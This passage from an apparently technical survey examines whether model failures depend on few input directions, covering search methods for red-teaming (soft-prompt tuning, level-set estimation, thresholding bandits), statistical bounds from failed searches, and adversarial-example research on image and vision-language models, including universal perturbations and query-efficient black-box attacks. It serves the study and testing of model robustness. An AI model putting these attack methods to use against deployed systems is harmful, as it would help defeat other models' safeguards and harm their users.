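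That is weaker than a small k, because the secondary inputs still had a measurable effect. A plain Gaussian process could handle them easily because it only had to learn which end of the range was better. A third standard problem has 388 inputs, three of which are known to be especially active. Hvarfner and colleagues' method did best on it without consistently identifying those three.

The linear model is also close to the low-dimension assumption, because a linear function of x has a single relevant direction. After the mapping onto the sphere, Doumont and colleagues' predictions depend on the position along one learned direction and on the distance from the centre. Their success could mean that the scores are nearly one-dimensional, or only that one rough direction is enough to keep improving from the search's current position.

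Papenmeier and colleagues attribute the plain methods' good results on problems with around 1,000 dimensions to local search rather than to an accurate model of the whole score. In the versions they recommend, many candidate points are copies of the best points so far with about 20 coordinates changed. For a red team, the plain methods are therefore a sensible default when the judge gives graded scores and the search starts where the score has a slope. If the score is exactly flat until a threshold, the exponential lower bounds apply to these methods too.

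### Soft prompts

A soft prompt is a list of vectors that a language model takes as input in place of word vectors. Researchers have searched random slices for soft prompts that improve a model's performance on a task.

Sun, Shao and colleagues (2022), in *Black-Box Tuning for Language-Model-as-a-Service*, did this for RoBERTa-Large, a model from 2019 that fills in missing words. Their soft prompt had 50 vectors of 1,024 numbers each, so d was 51,200. The method draws 50 random tokens from the vocabulary and takes their vectors as a starting prompt p₀. It then searches over prompts of the form

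p₀ + By,

where B is a fixed random matrix and y has 500 entries, each between −5 and 5. The search algorithm is CMA-ES, an evolution strategy that samples a cloud of points, keeps the best, and shifts and reshapes the cloud accordingly. Each query puts the soft prompt in front of all the training examples, 16 per class, and returns the model's average loss on them. The budget was 8,000 queries.

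On a sentiment task, this raised accuracy from 79.8 percent with a handwritten prompt to 89.6 percent. The average over seven tasks was 73.0, compared with 63.5 for soft prompts that Sun and colleagues trained with gradients in the full space. They suspected that the gradient method had overfitted the few training examples. Of the slice dimensions they tried, 200 worked best on the sentiment task and 500 on a news task. A 100-dimensional slice was generally too small to contain a good prompt.

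Two features of the set-up made the search easier than red-teaming usually is. Every query used the same examples, so the score had no noise. The score was also a continuous loss, so small changes to the prompt could change it. When Sun and colleagues used accuracy instead, the search did much worse, because most small changes left the number of correct answers the same.

Black-Box Tuning needs an interface that accepts vectors, which commercial chatbots don't offer. InstructZero, published in 2023, avoids this requirement by adding a second, open model. The search picks a point in a slice of about ten dimensions, and a random matrix turns it into a soft prompt for the open model. Given this soft prompt and a few examples of the task, the open model writes an instruction in ordinary language. The chatbot carries out the instruction, and a Gaussian process uses the resulting score to pick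 the next point. INSTINCT, from later the same year, keeps the open model but replaces the Gaussian process with a neural network, which predicts the score from the open model's internal representation of the soft prompt. It chooses the next prompt with a bandit rule that adds a bonus for uncertainty.

In both systems, every point the search selects leads to a readable text, so the tester doesn't have to find a real prompt near an arbitrary vector. However, the search can reach only texts that the open model would write. Different soft prompts can also produce the same instruction, so the score is constant over some patches of the slice and can jump between them.

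### How many dimensions the prompt gradients have

Black-Box Tuning's success suggested that good soft prompts need only a few hundred dimensions. *Projection-Free Evolution Strategies for Continuous Prompt Search* (Cai, Huang and He, 2026) tested this idea on RoBERTa-Large with seven language tasks from the GLUE benchmark, such as judging sentiment, judging grammaticality and detecting paraphrases.

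They drew 5,000 prompts of random tokens and computed the gradient of the task loss at each one, which is the direction in which a small change to the prompt would alter the loss fastest. They then estimated the dimension of this set of gradients from the distances between near neighbours. The estimate levelled off at around 250 on all seven tasks as prompts grew from 5 tokens (5,120 numbers) to 100 tokens (102,400 numbers).

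A second experiment compared a random 500-dimensional slice with the full space. Cai and colleagues shortened the prompt to five tokens so that CMA-ES could run in all 5,120 dimensions, and gave both searches the same starting prompt and 10,000 queries. The full-space search reached a lower training loss on every task.

| Task | Loss, full space | Loss, random slice |
|---|---|---|
| MRPC (paraphrase) | 0.025 | 0.041 |
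| MNLI (entailment) | 0.248 | 0.274 |
| QQP (duplicate questions) | 0.007 | 0.031 |
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 0.005 | 0.010 |
| RTE (entailment) | 0.061 | 0.085 |
| CoLA (grammaticality) | 0.042 | 0.070 |
| QNLI (question answering) | 0.016 | 0.020 |

They conclude that the prompt space has a low-dimensional structure but that random projection misses the promising regions. These findings seem to conflict, since a 500-dimensional slice should have room for a 250-dimensional structure.

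They are compatible because the gradients may form a curved set, which can span far more linear directions than a neighbour-based estimate of its dimension suggests. REMBO's argument makes the stronger assumption that all the gradients lie in one flat subspace of k dimensions. In that case, k must be at least the dimension of the set of gradients. The estimate of 250 is therefore evidence that k is at least about 250 on these tasks, but it sets no upper limit.

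The slice experiment gives some evidence that k is even larger. If the loss depended on at most 500 fixed directions and the search were unbounded, the slice would contain a prompt as good as any in the full space. But the slice search ended with a higher loss on all seven tasks. This result isn't conclusive, because the search may have stopped before finding the best prompt in its slice, or that prompt may have been too far from the starting point.

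The estimate of 250 may also be too low. Methods based on near neighbours tend to underestimate high dimensions when points are very sparse, as 5,000 points are here. By a rough calculation, 5,000 random gradients spread evenly over about 5,000 perpendicular directions would also give an estimate of around 250 with Cai and colleagues' distance measure. The levelling-off for longer prompts is still informative, because an even spread over 102,400 directions would give an estimate several times higher.

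Cai and colleagues report that the final prompts of the two searches were about 1.4 times as far from each other as the full-space prompt was from the start, and they infer that improving the slice's prompt could take more work than starting again. But both searches moved about the same distance, and two moves of equal length at right angles end √2, or about 1.41, times that length apart. The reported distances imply that the two moves were within one degree of perpendicular on every task. The searches found different prompts, both with fairly low loss, which suggests that good prompts lie in many directions from the start. "Misses the promising regions" is therefore perhaps too strong.

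Searching only the slice seems to have limited overfitting. Cai and colleagues' full-space method uses a simpler evolution strategy. Its step size adapts about ten times faster than under the standard rule for 51,200 dimensions, because they set it for 500. The method roughly matched Black-Box Tuning's training loss on most tasks, but did worse on the test data until they added a term that rewards the model for putting more probability on the permitted answers. With that term, the better of their two versions scored 90.4 percent on sentiment, compared with 88.0 for Black-Box Tuning, which they ran without it. Limiting overfitting is less useful to a red team looking for a single failing input, because such an input doesn't have to work on other examples.

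### From task prompts to failures

Soft-prompt searches look for one prompt that makes a model do a task well, and they can succeed because many such prompts exist, whatever the value of k. Success in a slice therefore isn't evidence that the score has few relevant directions, and it is even weaker evidence about failures. A task loss averages over many examples and changes with almost any change to the prompt, but a failure score may be zero for nearly all prompts, which leaves no gradient to measure. A slice that reaches one fault can also miss the others.

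The measured gradients come from a 355-million-parameter fill-in-the-blank model run on strings of random tokens, which are unlike anything a user would write. To learn how many directions a chatbot's failures depend on, a researcher would have to take gradients of a graded failure score at realistic prompts and count the linearly independent directions they span.

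## From finding one failure to mapping a failure region

A search that keeps its regret low has few queries left for mapping the model's failure regions.

Suppose the highest expected score is 0.9, the failure threshold is 0.5, and a search of n = 10,000 queries has a total regret of √n, or 100. Each query at or below the threshold adds at least 0.4 to the regret, so the search made at most 250 such queries. Each query in a separate failure region whose worst prompt scores 0.6 adds at least 0.3, so the search made at most 333 queries there.

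Some evaluators therefore measure coverage. *Manifold of Failure* divides its space of prompts into 625 cells, keeps the highest-scoring prompt found in each, and reports both the share of cells filled and the highest score. *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* (2026), which tests models that control robots, adds up the highest failure rate found in each cell, so ten near-copies of one failure in the same cell count no more than the worst of them. But a cell may have no recorded failure because the search hardly tested it.

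### Level-set estimation

Level-set estimation aims to classify every point as above or below a threshold h. In *Active Learning For Identifying Function Threshold Boundaries*, Bryan, Schneider and colleagues (2005) wanted to find all the cosmological parameter values compatible with measurements of the microwave background.

Their rule, called straddle, fits a Gaussian process and tests the candidate with the highest value of

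1.96σ − |μ − h|,

where μ is the predicted score and σ its standard deviation. The value is high for points that are uncertain and predicted to lie near the threshold. The next table compares it with the upper confidence bound that a search for the maximum would use, for three prompts and h = 0.5.

| Prompt | μ | σ | Upper confidence bound | Straddle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.996 | −0.104 |
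| B | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.746 | 0.146 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.592 | 0.092 |

A search for the maximum would test A next. Straddle tests B, because A is almost certainly a failure already.

On a two-dimensional test function, straddle needed 106 queries on average to classify 99 percent of points correctly, compared with 207 for always testing the most uncertain point and 617 for random sampling. On a four-dimensional function, the three methods took 1,265, 2,320 and 6,254 queries, respectively, to reach 95 percent accuracy. Choosing points only by how likely they were to be misclassified, measured by entropy, often led to repeated testing around one piece of the boundary that had already been found.

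Gotovos, Casati and colleagues (2013), in *Active Learning for Level Set Estimation*, turned this idea into an algorithm with a guarantee. Their algorithm, LSE, works on a finite list of candidates, such as a pool of real prompts. Each round has four steps:

1. Compute a confidence interval for every unclassified prompt, and keep only the part that overlaps with all its earlier intervals.
2. Classify a prompt as a failure if the lower end of its interval plus a tolerance ε is above h. Classify it as safe if the upper end minus ε is at or below h.
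3. Among the remaining prompts, choose the most ambiguous, whose interval extends furthest beyond h on its shorter side.
4. Test that prompt and update the Gaussian process.

With h = 0.5 and ε = 0.05, a prompt whose interval has shrunk to 0.46–0.60 counts as a failure. The algorithm stops when it has classified every prompt.

The guarantee assumes that the true score is a random draw from the Gaussian process that LSE uses. With probability at least 1 − δ, every classification is then correct except for prompts within ε of the threshold. The algorithm needs at most about T queries, where

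T / (β_T γ_T) ≥ C/ε².

Here C is a constant, β_T grows with the logarithm of the number of prompts, and γ_T is the most information that T scores can give about the function. For a commonly used, very smooth Gaussian process, the condition becomes T / (log T)^(d+2) ≥ C/ε², with a different constant. At T = 10,000, the denominator is about 7,200 in two dimensions and about 10^742 in 768 dimensions, so the guarantee is useless in a full-size embedding space.

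Gotovos and colleagues add two extensions that suit red teams. The threshold can be a fraction of the unknown maximum, such as 80 percent of the worst score, which raises the query bound by a factor of at most four. The algorithm can also choose 30 points at a time for parallel testing, with only a slight loss of accuracy per query.

Almost the same algorithm can be used to find a maximum or to map a region. *Truncated Variance Reduction* (Bogunovic, Scarlett and colleagues, 2016) uses one method for both. When searching for a maximum, the method reduces uncertainty about the points that could still be the maximum, and when mapping a region, it does so for the points it has not yet classified.

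### Thresholding bandits

If the tester has already divided the relevant directions into cells, they can treat each cell as one arm of a bandit. Mapping the failure region is then a thresholding bandit problem, where the goal is to find every cell whose failure rate is above a threshold, not only the cell with the highest rate. *An optimal algorithm for the Thresholding Bandit Problem* (Locatelli, Gutzeit and Carpentier, 2016) compares this to an exam rather than a contest.

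They show that the difficulty depends on

H = sum over all arms of 1 / (|μᵢ − h| + ε)²,

where μᵢ is now the expected score of arm i. After T tests, the probability of misclassifying any arm by more than ε falls roughly as exp(−T/H), up to a constant in the exponent. No algorithm can do better than this in general, even if it knows every arm's distance from the threshold.

In the example of the model that fails on formal and long prompts, there are 25 cells. If the failing cell has an expected score of 1, the others have 0, and the threshold h is 0.5, each cell contributes 4 to H, for a total of 100. If three of the harmless cells score 0.45 instead, they contribute 400 each and H rises to 1,288. Most of the sampling then goes to these borderline cells, which a developer may not need to classify exactly. Accepting errors within 0.1 of the threshold lowers H to 194.

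The algorithm, called APT, tests each arm once and then repeatedly tests the one with the lowest value of

√Nᵢ · (|average score − h| + ε),

where Nᵢ is its number of tests so far. With ε = 0, a cell that averages 0.55 needs 64 tests to reach the value that a cell averaging 0.9 has after one. APT doesn't need to know the noise level or the budget.

This criterion counts a single misclassified cell as a complete failure. *Thresholding Bandit with Optimal Aggregate Regret* (Tao, Blanco and colleagues, 2019) instead minimizes the expected number of misclassified arms, which makes more sense for a map with many borderline cells.

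Known structure in the scores can reduce the testing needed. Varude, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) show in *Threshold-Based Optimal Arm Selection in Monotonic Bandits* that when expected scores rise from one arm to the next and the goal is to find the first arm above the threshold, only the arms next to the threshold appear in the lower bound on long-run regret. *LinearAPT* (2024) and *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Level Set Estimation* (2021) cover scores that are linear in known features, so testing one arm also gives information about the others.

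### How many cells a map needs

Suppose the tester knows the k relevant directions and scales each to run from 0 to 1. A map at resolution e divides each direction into 1/e intervals, so it has e^(−k) cells.

At e = 0.2, this is 25 cells for k = 2, 3,125 for k = 5 and 9,765,625 for k = 10. Halving e multiplies these numbers by 4, 32 and 1,024.

One accurate test per cell may still not be enough. A cell's corners are 0.1·√k from its centre, so with a Lipschitz constant of 2, the score at a corner can differ from the score at the centre by up to 0.28 for k = 2 and 0.63 for k = 10. In ten dimensions, a score of zero at the centre therefore doesn't rule out a failure near a corner.

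The tester can save queries if only the boundary of the failure region is unknown. Suppose failures become more likely as length increases, whatever the other properties are. Then, for each combination of the other k − 1 properties, the five length intervals switch from safe to failing at most once. Bisection finds the switch in at most three tests, so mapping the whole region takes at most 3 · e^(−(k−1)) tests.

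| Relevant directions (k) | Tests for every cell | Columns | Tests with bisection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 5 | 15 |
| 5 | 3,125 | 625 | 1,875 |
| 10 | 9,765,625 | 1,953,125 | 5,859,375 |

At a resolution of e = 0.01 with k = 2, bisection takes 700 tests instead of 10,000. However, the exponent of 1/e in the number of tests only falls from k to k − 1.

Better algorithms can't avoid this growth for a general Lipschitz score. Bachoc, Cesari and Gerchinovitz (2020) prove in *The Sample Complexity of Level Set Approximation* that the boundary of a continuous score in d dimensions has a dimension of at least d − 1. The highest score can occur at a single point, so finding the worst prompt can take far fewer queries than mapping the failure region. If the relevant directions are unknown, the search has to map a boundary of at least 767 dimensions in a 768-dimensional space, even if k is 2.

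Their algorithm cuts the space into cubes and tests the centre of each. It discards cubes where the centre's score is too far from the threshold for any point in the cube to reach it, then subdivides the rest. For Lipschitz scores, the worst-case number of queries is of order ε^(−d), the same as for a plain grid, where ε is the allowed error in the score. The exponent falls to d/2 if the slopes also change gradually, although the constants still grow exponentially with d. Gotovos and colleagues' bound grows more slowly as ε shrinks because it assumes a far smoother score.

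With noisy scores, the relevant dimension is that of the zone near the threshold. *Multiscale Gaussian Process Level Set Estimation* (Shekhar and Javidi, 2019) describes an algorithm that tests a cell until the uncertainty from noise is smaller than the score's possible variation inside the cell, and then splits it. For a smooth score, the algorithm's error after n queries falls as n^(−1/(z+2)), up to logarithmic factors, where z is now the dimension of that zone. If the score crosses the threshold at a clear slope, z is k − 1 for a tester who knows the k directions. Halving the error then takes 8 times as many queries for k = 2 and 2,048 times as many for k = 10.

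### A map in a thousand dimensions

*High-dimensional Level Set Estimation with Trust Regions and Double Acquisition Functions* (Ngo, Phan Trong and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless introduces an algorithm, TRLSE, that gives useful classifications in up to 1,000 dimensions. TRLSE uses a set of small boxes, each with its own Gaussian process. It moves each box to the point inside it whose predicted score is nearest the threshold. The box grows if its range of plausible scores is centred near the threshold and shrinks otherwise. When a box becomes too small, TRLSE replaces it with a new one where the straddle value is highest in the rest of the space.

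On eight problems with 10 to 1,000 dimensions, TRLSE was at least as good as the alternatives in most cases. Straddle by itself found almost none of the points above the threshold in the two 1,000-dimensional problems, because its uncertainty was so large everywhere that it chose points almost at random.

This is consistent with the cell count because Ngo and colleagues measure accuracy on a sample of test points, and a classifier can be accurate on that sample while missing a small failure region. Their two largest problems are also smooth polynomials, which are much easier to extrapolate than a judge's verdicts on a chatbot. The accuracy guarantee covers points outside the final boxes and tightens with the number of boxes started. It again assumes that the score comes from a known Gaussian process.

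### Several failure modes

Suppose a model has ten failure modes that each depend on two directions, and a prompt fails if it triggers at least one of them:

r(x) = max( g₁(A₁x), …, g₁₀(A₁₀x) ),

where each matrix Aⱼ has two rows. Together the modes can span twenty directions, or fewer if they share some. If prompt length plays a part in all ten, for example, the total is at most eleven.

Mapping the joint twenty-dimensional space at e = 0.2 takes 5^20 cells, about 95 trillion, while mapping each of the ten modes separately takes 25 cells per mode, or 250 in all. To map a mode, the tester starts from a harmless prompt and varies that mode's two properties while keeping the other eighteen fixed. A prompt fails whenever it falls in a failure cell on any of the ten maps, so the 250 tests determine the result for all 95 trillion cells.

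The saving depends on the failure modes acting independently. If formal wording makes the model refuse requests that would otherwise trigger another failure, separate maps will be wrong for some combinations.

The tester also has to know which directions belong to the same mode. CAB-LP estimates only the subspace that all the directions span, and each direction it returns can mix several modes. It may also miss a rare mode, because such a mode adds little to the average squared slope. A tester can instead start with one known failure from each mode. If no other mode is active nearby, the slopes around that failure involve only that mode's two directions. The work of learning all the directions then grows in proportion to the number of modes.

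Finding those starting points takes more queries than finding a single failure. If each of ten separate failure modes accounts for 0.1 percent of random prompts, random sampling takes an average of 100 queries to find the first failure and about 2,900 to find all ten modes. If one mode is ten times rarer than the rest, it takes about 30,000 queries to have a 95 percent chance of finding that mode.

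### What an unsuccessful search proves

A team that finds no failures can still put a limit on how common they are, provided it chose its prompts independently at random. If a fraction p of prompts fail, the chance that n random prompts all pass is (1 − p)^n. This is 5 percent when p is about

ln(20)/n ≈ 3/n.

With 95 percent confidence, the failure rate is therefore below about 0.3 percent after 1,000 passes and below about 0.03 percent after 10,000. The bound doesn't depend on d, k or the smoothness of the score.

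The bound applies only to the kind of prompts the team sampled. If users send a million such prompts a day, a rate of 0.03 percent still means 300 failures a day. An attacker who looks for failures isn't sampling at random, so the bound doesn't limit that attacker's success rate. The tests must also be independent. A hundred paraphrases of each of 100 prompts may provide little more evidence than 100 independent tests, which would only support a bound of about 3 percent. If the judge misses half of all failures, the bound doubles.

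An adaptive search gives no such bound by itself. Suppose a search starts from a few cooking questions and changes a few words at a time, keeping whatever raises the score. It could make 10,000 queries, all about food, and never discover that the model fails on a fifth of all legal questions.

Some further assumption has to connect the tested prompts to the untested ones. If the Lipschitz constant is known, each low score rules out failures within a ball around the tested prompt, and the search proves that there are no failures if these balls cover the whole space. *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models* (2026), which tests models that grade the steps of a solution, makes a similar point that filling all 25 cells of its grid, five types of edit at five strengths, does not cover every possible text. A worst-case guarantee would need a measure of distance between attacks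 and a limit on how far any attack can be from a tested one. LSE's guarantee instead assumes that the Gaussian process correctly describes the score.

A team can avoid these assumptions by setting aside part of the budget for random tests. If 3,000 of its 10,000 queries use independent random prompts and none causes a failure, the failure rate is below about 0.1 percent, regardless of how the search chose the other 7,000.

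## Whether vision models fail along few input directions

Image classifiers are convenient for finding failure directions because any combination of pixel values is a valid input, and open models also provide gradients. Most of the evidence concerns adversarial examples, which are images that a model misclassifies after a small, deliberately chosen change. This change, called a perturbation, is a vector δ added to the image x, and its size is limited by a budget ε.

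Every image can have many failures near it even if the failure directions differ from image to image. The effective dimension k of the whole model is small only if different images share the same few failure directions.

### Attacks inside random subspaces

Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023), in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, measured how much less effective an attack becomes when restricted to a random subspace of the input space. They attacked a small convolutional network on the handwritten digits of MNIST (784 numbers per image), a ResNet9 on the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10 (3,072 numbers) and a ResNet50 on ImageNet (150,528 numbers). For each test image they drew a new random subspace of dimension s, usually by picking s pixel values at random and freezing the rest, and took 16 gradient steps towards misclassification within it. They repeated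 this for many combinations of s and the perturbation limit ε.

The success rate fell as s shrank, but it dropped sharply only when s was below about 10 percent of the ambient dimension d. The curves of success against ε had nearly the same shape for every s and differed only in horizontal scale. Success therefore depends on the single quantity

ε · (s/d)^(1/q), where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

The number p specifies how the budget measures size. If the budget limits the largest change to any pixel value, p is infinite and q is 1. If it limits the Euclidean length of the perturbation, p and q are both 2. The next table shows how much larger ε must be to match an attack on the whole image.

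| Share of dimensions available | Limit on each pixel value (p = ∞) | Limit on length (p = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 10 times | 3.2 times |
| 1 percent | 100 times | 10 times |
| 0.1 percent | 1,000 times | 32 times |

This formula has no threshold at 10 percent. An attacker with ten times the necessary budget can still succeed using only 10 percent of the pixels, so the 10 percent figure probably reflects the budgets that Godfrey and colleagues tested.

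### Deriving the law from a linear classifier

The same law follows from a classifier with two classes that assigns the label by the sign of

f(x) = w·x + b.

To change the label given by a linear classifier f(x) = w·x + b, the attacker must shift f by |w·x + b|. When the budget limits the change to each pixel value, the best attack moves every available value by ε in the harmful direction, which shifts f by ε times the sum of |wᵢ| over the available pixels. A random choice of s of the d pixels contains s/d of the full sum on average, so ε must be d/s times as large.

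When the budget limits length, the best attack moves along the available part of w and shifts f by ε times the length of that part. The squared length is the sum of wᵢ² over the available pixels, which is on average a share s/d of the total, so the length is multiplied by √(s/d). For general p above 1, the attack shifts f by ε·(Σ|wᵢ|^q)^(1/q), so the exponent on s/d is 1/q.

The law fails at p = 1, where the constraint limits the total change over all pixels. The attacker then puts the whole change on the pixel with the largest |wᵢ|. Because the exponent 1/q is zero, the formula predicts that s has no effect, but the largest weight among a few random pixels is usually smaller than the largest overall. If the weights follow a normal distribution, Godfrey and colleagues' estimate implies that an attack limited to 8 of MNIST's 784 pixels is about half as strong as one that can use them all.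 In their experiments, correcting the law with this estimate worked fairly well for the smallest subspaces but overcorrected for larger ones.

The derivation of the law uses only one image at a time, so it works equally well if every image has its own w. The law is therefore not evidence that k is small, even though a linear classifier has only one relevant direction. Godfrey and colleagues drew a new subspace for each image, so their experiments can't show whether a model has one failure direction or thousands.

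### Adversarially viable subspaces

A subspace is useful to an attacker if it contains a good part of the gradient at most images. Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert (2022), in *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations*, make this precise. Let η(x) be the gradient of f at x, scaled to length one. A subspace is adversarially (α, δ)-viable if, with probability at least 1 − δ, the part of η(x) that lies in it has length at least α. (Here δ is a probability, not a perturbation.)

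A random subspace of dimension s captures about √(s/d) of the gradient's length, as REMBO's random slices do for any fixed direction. The squared length of η(x) is 1, and by symmetry each of d perpendicular random directions captures 1/d of it on average. Any s of them therefore capture s/d on average, so the captured length is about √(s/d), which is 0.1 for d = 150,528 and s = 1,505. In high dimensions this length hardly varies, and here the chance that it falls below 0.08 is less than one in a trillion.

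Dohmatob and colleagues prove that, for classifiers whose gradients are large enough and change slowly, an attack in such a subspace fools the classifier on at least the share of images whose margin is below αε/2, minus small corrections. The margin is f(x) divided by the length of its gradient, which is roughly the distance to the boundary between the classes. This result explains how attacks in random subspaces can work in practice. SimBA, an attack from 2019, changes as few as 1,665 random coordinates of an ImageNet image and succeeds more than 98.6 percent of the time, as Dohmatob and colleagues report.

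The same definition gives a test for shared directions. The candidates are the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues of the covariance matrix of η(x), computed over many images. If the k largest eigenvalues add up to s_k, their eigenvectors span a subspace that is (α, (1 − s_k)/(1 − α²))-viable. If ten directions account for 0.9 of the total, for example, at least 87 percent of images have half or more of their gradient's length in those directions. Ten random directions in MNIST's 784 dimensions would capture about 11 percent of that length.

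Dohmatob and colleagues ran this test on several networks, including one trained to tell the digits 0 and 8 apart. Using gradients at 1,000 examples, they found one eigenvalue much larger than all the others, and moving other images along the corresponding direction quickly changed how the network labeled them. A search for few directions needs this pattern, but one would most expect to find it in a task with two simple classes.

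### Counting failure directions around one image

Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, counted how many perpendicular perturbations fool a network on the same image. For a fully connected network on MNIST, they found 44 on average, of which 25 also fooled a second network. For a pair of convolutional networks, an average of 15 fooled the first, and 2 of those also fooled the second.

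These counts depend mostly on how far the attacker's budget exceeds the distance to the boundary. Tramèr and colleagues prove that at most 1/α² perpendicular directions can each have a correlation of α with a given gradient. If the budget is 6.7 times the distance to the boundary, the attacker needs a correlation of only 0.15, which up to 44 perpendicular directions can have. A linear classifier with k = 1 could therefore produce the same count.

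Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues used a stricter procedure in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026). For each of 100 CIFAR-10 images, they looked for the shortest perturbation that changes the label, then the shortest one perpendicular to it, and so on up to 50, keeping all pixel values within range. The distance to the boundary grew slowly and smoothly from one perturbation to the next. Even the fiftieth was barely visible for normally trained networks.

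Finding 50 perpendicular perturbations suggests that at least 50 directions affect the label near a single image, and k for the whole model can't be smaller. If the label depended on only k directions, the shortest perturbation would lie within their span, because any other component would add length without affecting the label. The same holds for each later perturbation, so after k steps nothing perpendicular to the earlier ones could change the label. A linear classifier with ten classes, for example, would allow only nine. The argument is approximate, because the solver doesn't always find the shortest perturbation and the limits on pixel values can change its direction. But if only a few directions mattered, small errors in the early steps would still leave the later boundaries far from the image, and Paiton and colleagues found them close.

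They also found that the training method affects the boundaries more than the architecture does. Adversarial training, which trains a network on adversarial examples, moved the boundaries further from the images and made them flatter. A count for one model may therefore not hold for the same architecture trained differently.

Measurements of whole class regions give much higher estimates of dimension. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, started from random noise and followed the gradient until a network assigned the image to a chosen class with at least 90 percent confidence. They computed the participation ratio of the resulting images, which estimates how many directions carry a substantial share of the variance. The ratio was about 3,060 out of 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 network, compared with about 10 for natural images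 of one class. For the vision-language model CLIP, it was above 135,000 out of 150,528, even when the target text was gibberish.

Like Fort and colleagues' random slices, this result describes the size of the class regions, not k. The starting noise images also vary in every direction, so moving them a short distance would keep the participation ratio high.

### Directions that many images share

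The best evidence of shared directions comes from universal perturbations, single patterns that cause a network to misclassify most images. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) reports patterns that fooled six ImageNet networks on 78 to 94 percent of images. A pattern computed for one network, VGG-19, fooled each of the other five on more than half of the images.

To explain this, the study computed the shortest adversarial perturbation for each of many images. This vector is perpendicular to the boundary near the image, so it gives the boundary's local orientation. The singular values of the matrix containing all these vectors declined quickly, whereas they would have declined slowly if the orientations were unrelated. A random vector from the span of the first 100 singular vectors fooled about 38 percent of new images, while a random vector of the same length from the full space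 fooled 10 percent.

A random vector is as likely to point away from an image's nearest boundary as towards it. If each image had one flat boundary, random vectors would therefore fool at most half of the images on average, which makes 38 percent a high rate. The computed universal perturbation points towards the boundary for most images, and it fooled 85 percent at the same length.

About a hundred directions out of roughly 150,000 capture much of what these decision boundaries have in common, but a hundred is still far too many for a search over a grid of cells. The singular values also don't drop sharply after the hundredth, and five universal perturbations for the same network were nearly perpendicular to one another. A follow-up, *Robustness of classifiers to universal perturbations* (2017), attributes the existence of such perturbations to a shared subspace in which the boundaries curve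 towards the data.

A tester with access to gradients can use very few images to find a single direction that fools a model on many others. In *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017) looked for the perturbation that most changes an early layer's output, summed over a batch of images. They approximated the change by multiplying the perturbation by the layer's Jacobian, its matrix of partial derivatives. A batch of 64 images gave a perturbation that fooled VGG-19 on 60 percent of 50,000 images, and a batch of 16 gave one that fooled it on 56 percent. The best rate for ResNet50 was 44 percent. They suggest that such perturbations disrupt edge detection, which many networks learn in their first layers.

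### What shared structure saves in queries

A tester who sees only a model's scores can exploit regularities shared by all images without having to learn them from the model. Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018), in *Prior Convictions*, attacked the ImageNet classifier Inception v3, which takes 268,203 numbers as input. Estimating one gradient by stepping along each axis would require 268,204 queries. An attack can succeed with a less accurate gradient. With the right sign for a random 20 percent of the gradient's entries and random signs for the rest, a single step fooled the network on more than 60 percent of images.

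Their bandit algorithm uses two patterns in the gradients. Gradients at successive steps of an attack are correlated at about 0.9, so the algorithm carries its estimate over from one step to the next. Neighbouring pixels also often have similar gradients, so it can estimate one value for a whole tile of pixels. On the images that an earlier method could attack, the average number of queries fell from 1,735 to 1,214 with the first pattern and to 703 with both. The share of images on which the attack did not succeed within 10,000 queries fell from 22.2 to 4.6 percent.

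The reduction in queries is large, but it differs from the one CAB-LP is meant to provide. Ilyas and colleagues estimate a new gradient for every image, and the queries used on one image yield a failure for that image only. They also note that the gradients are not sparse, which rules out shortcuts that work only when a few pixels matter.

Restricting a search to fewer dimensions might help because there is less to search, but the choice of dimensions also matters, at least on ImageNet. *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation* (2018) speeds up a black-box attack by drawing its random steps from low frequencies, which vary gradually across an image. More of the directions there lead to failure. *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations* (2019) compares low frequencies with the same number of high, middle or randomly chosen ones. Low frequencies always worked best on ImageNet, but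 they had no such advantage on the much smaller images of CIFAR-10.

Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation*, learned the subspace from a different model than the one they attacked. They trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs its input, on gradients from this reference model and a separate set of images. They then restricted the random steps of existing attacks to patterns the autoencoder can produce. For Ilyas and colleagues' bandit attack on ImageNet, the median length of the smallest successful perturbation fell from 10.55 to about 4. This is good evidence that useful patterns carry over between images and models, although the autoencoder's patterns need not form a flat subspace.

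Liu and colleagues also argue that adversarial perturbations have low rank in general, but neither of their two arguments limits k. First, they show that if the network is roughly linear around an image, the steps of an attack on that image lie in a space with no more dimensions than there are classes. That space changes from image to image. Second, they treat each perturbation as a grid of pixels and find that keeping only the top 20 percent of its singular values barely weakens it, raising the median length needed from 2.27 to 2.44. So each perturbation is a fairly simple pattern, but a model could be vulnerable to a different one on every image.

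### Vision-language models

Researchers have built universal perturbations for models that process images and text together. *Hierarchical Refinement of Universal Multimodal Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) learns an image pattern and a word substitution on one model and applies them to others. *LAMP* (2026) does something similar for models that take several images at once, where the attacker may control only some of the images. These attacks search for directions that work across images, but finding one doesn't show how many exist.

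Ramanaik, Callies and colleagues (2026), in *On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models*, examined Gemma 3, Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-1.5, whose layers each contain matrices that amplify some input directions and almost erase others. Ordinary attacks tended to push the model's internal representations towards the almost-erased directions. An attack that explicitly targeted those directions damaged Qwen's image descriptions 8 to 20 percent more than the best alternative, by one measure of similarity in meaning. For Gemma, the gain was at most 0.8 percent.

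The weights fix these internal directions, so they are the same for every image. But the attack optimized a separate perturbation for each image, over 1,000 gradient steps, and many different pixel changes can lead to the same internal direction. Internal directions are also a poor starting point for attacking another model. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) found in tests on image classifiers that attacks on pixels often carried over to other networks, while attacks on internal representations hardly ever did.

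### Pose, weather and rendering

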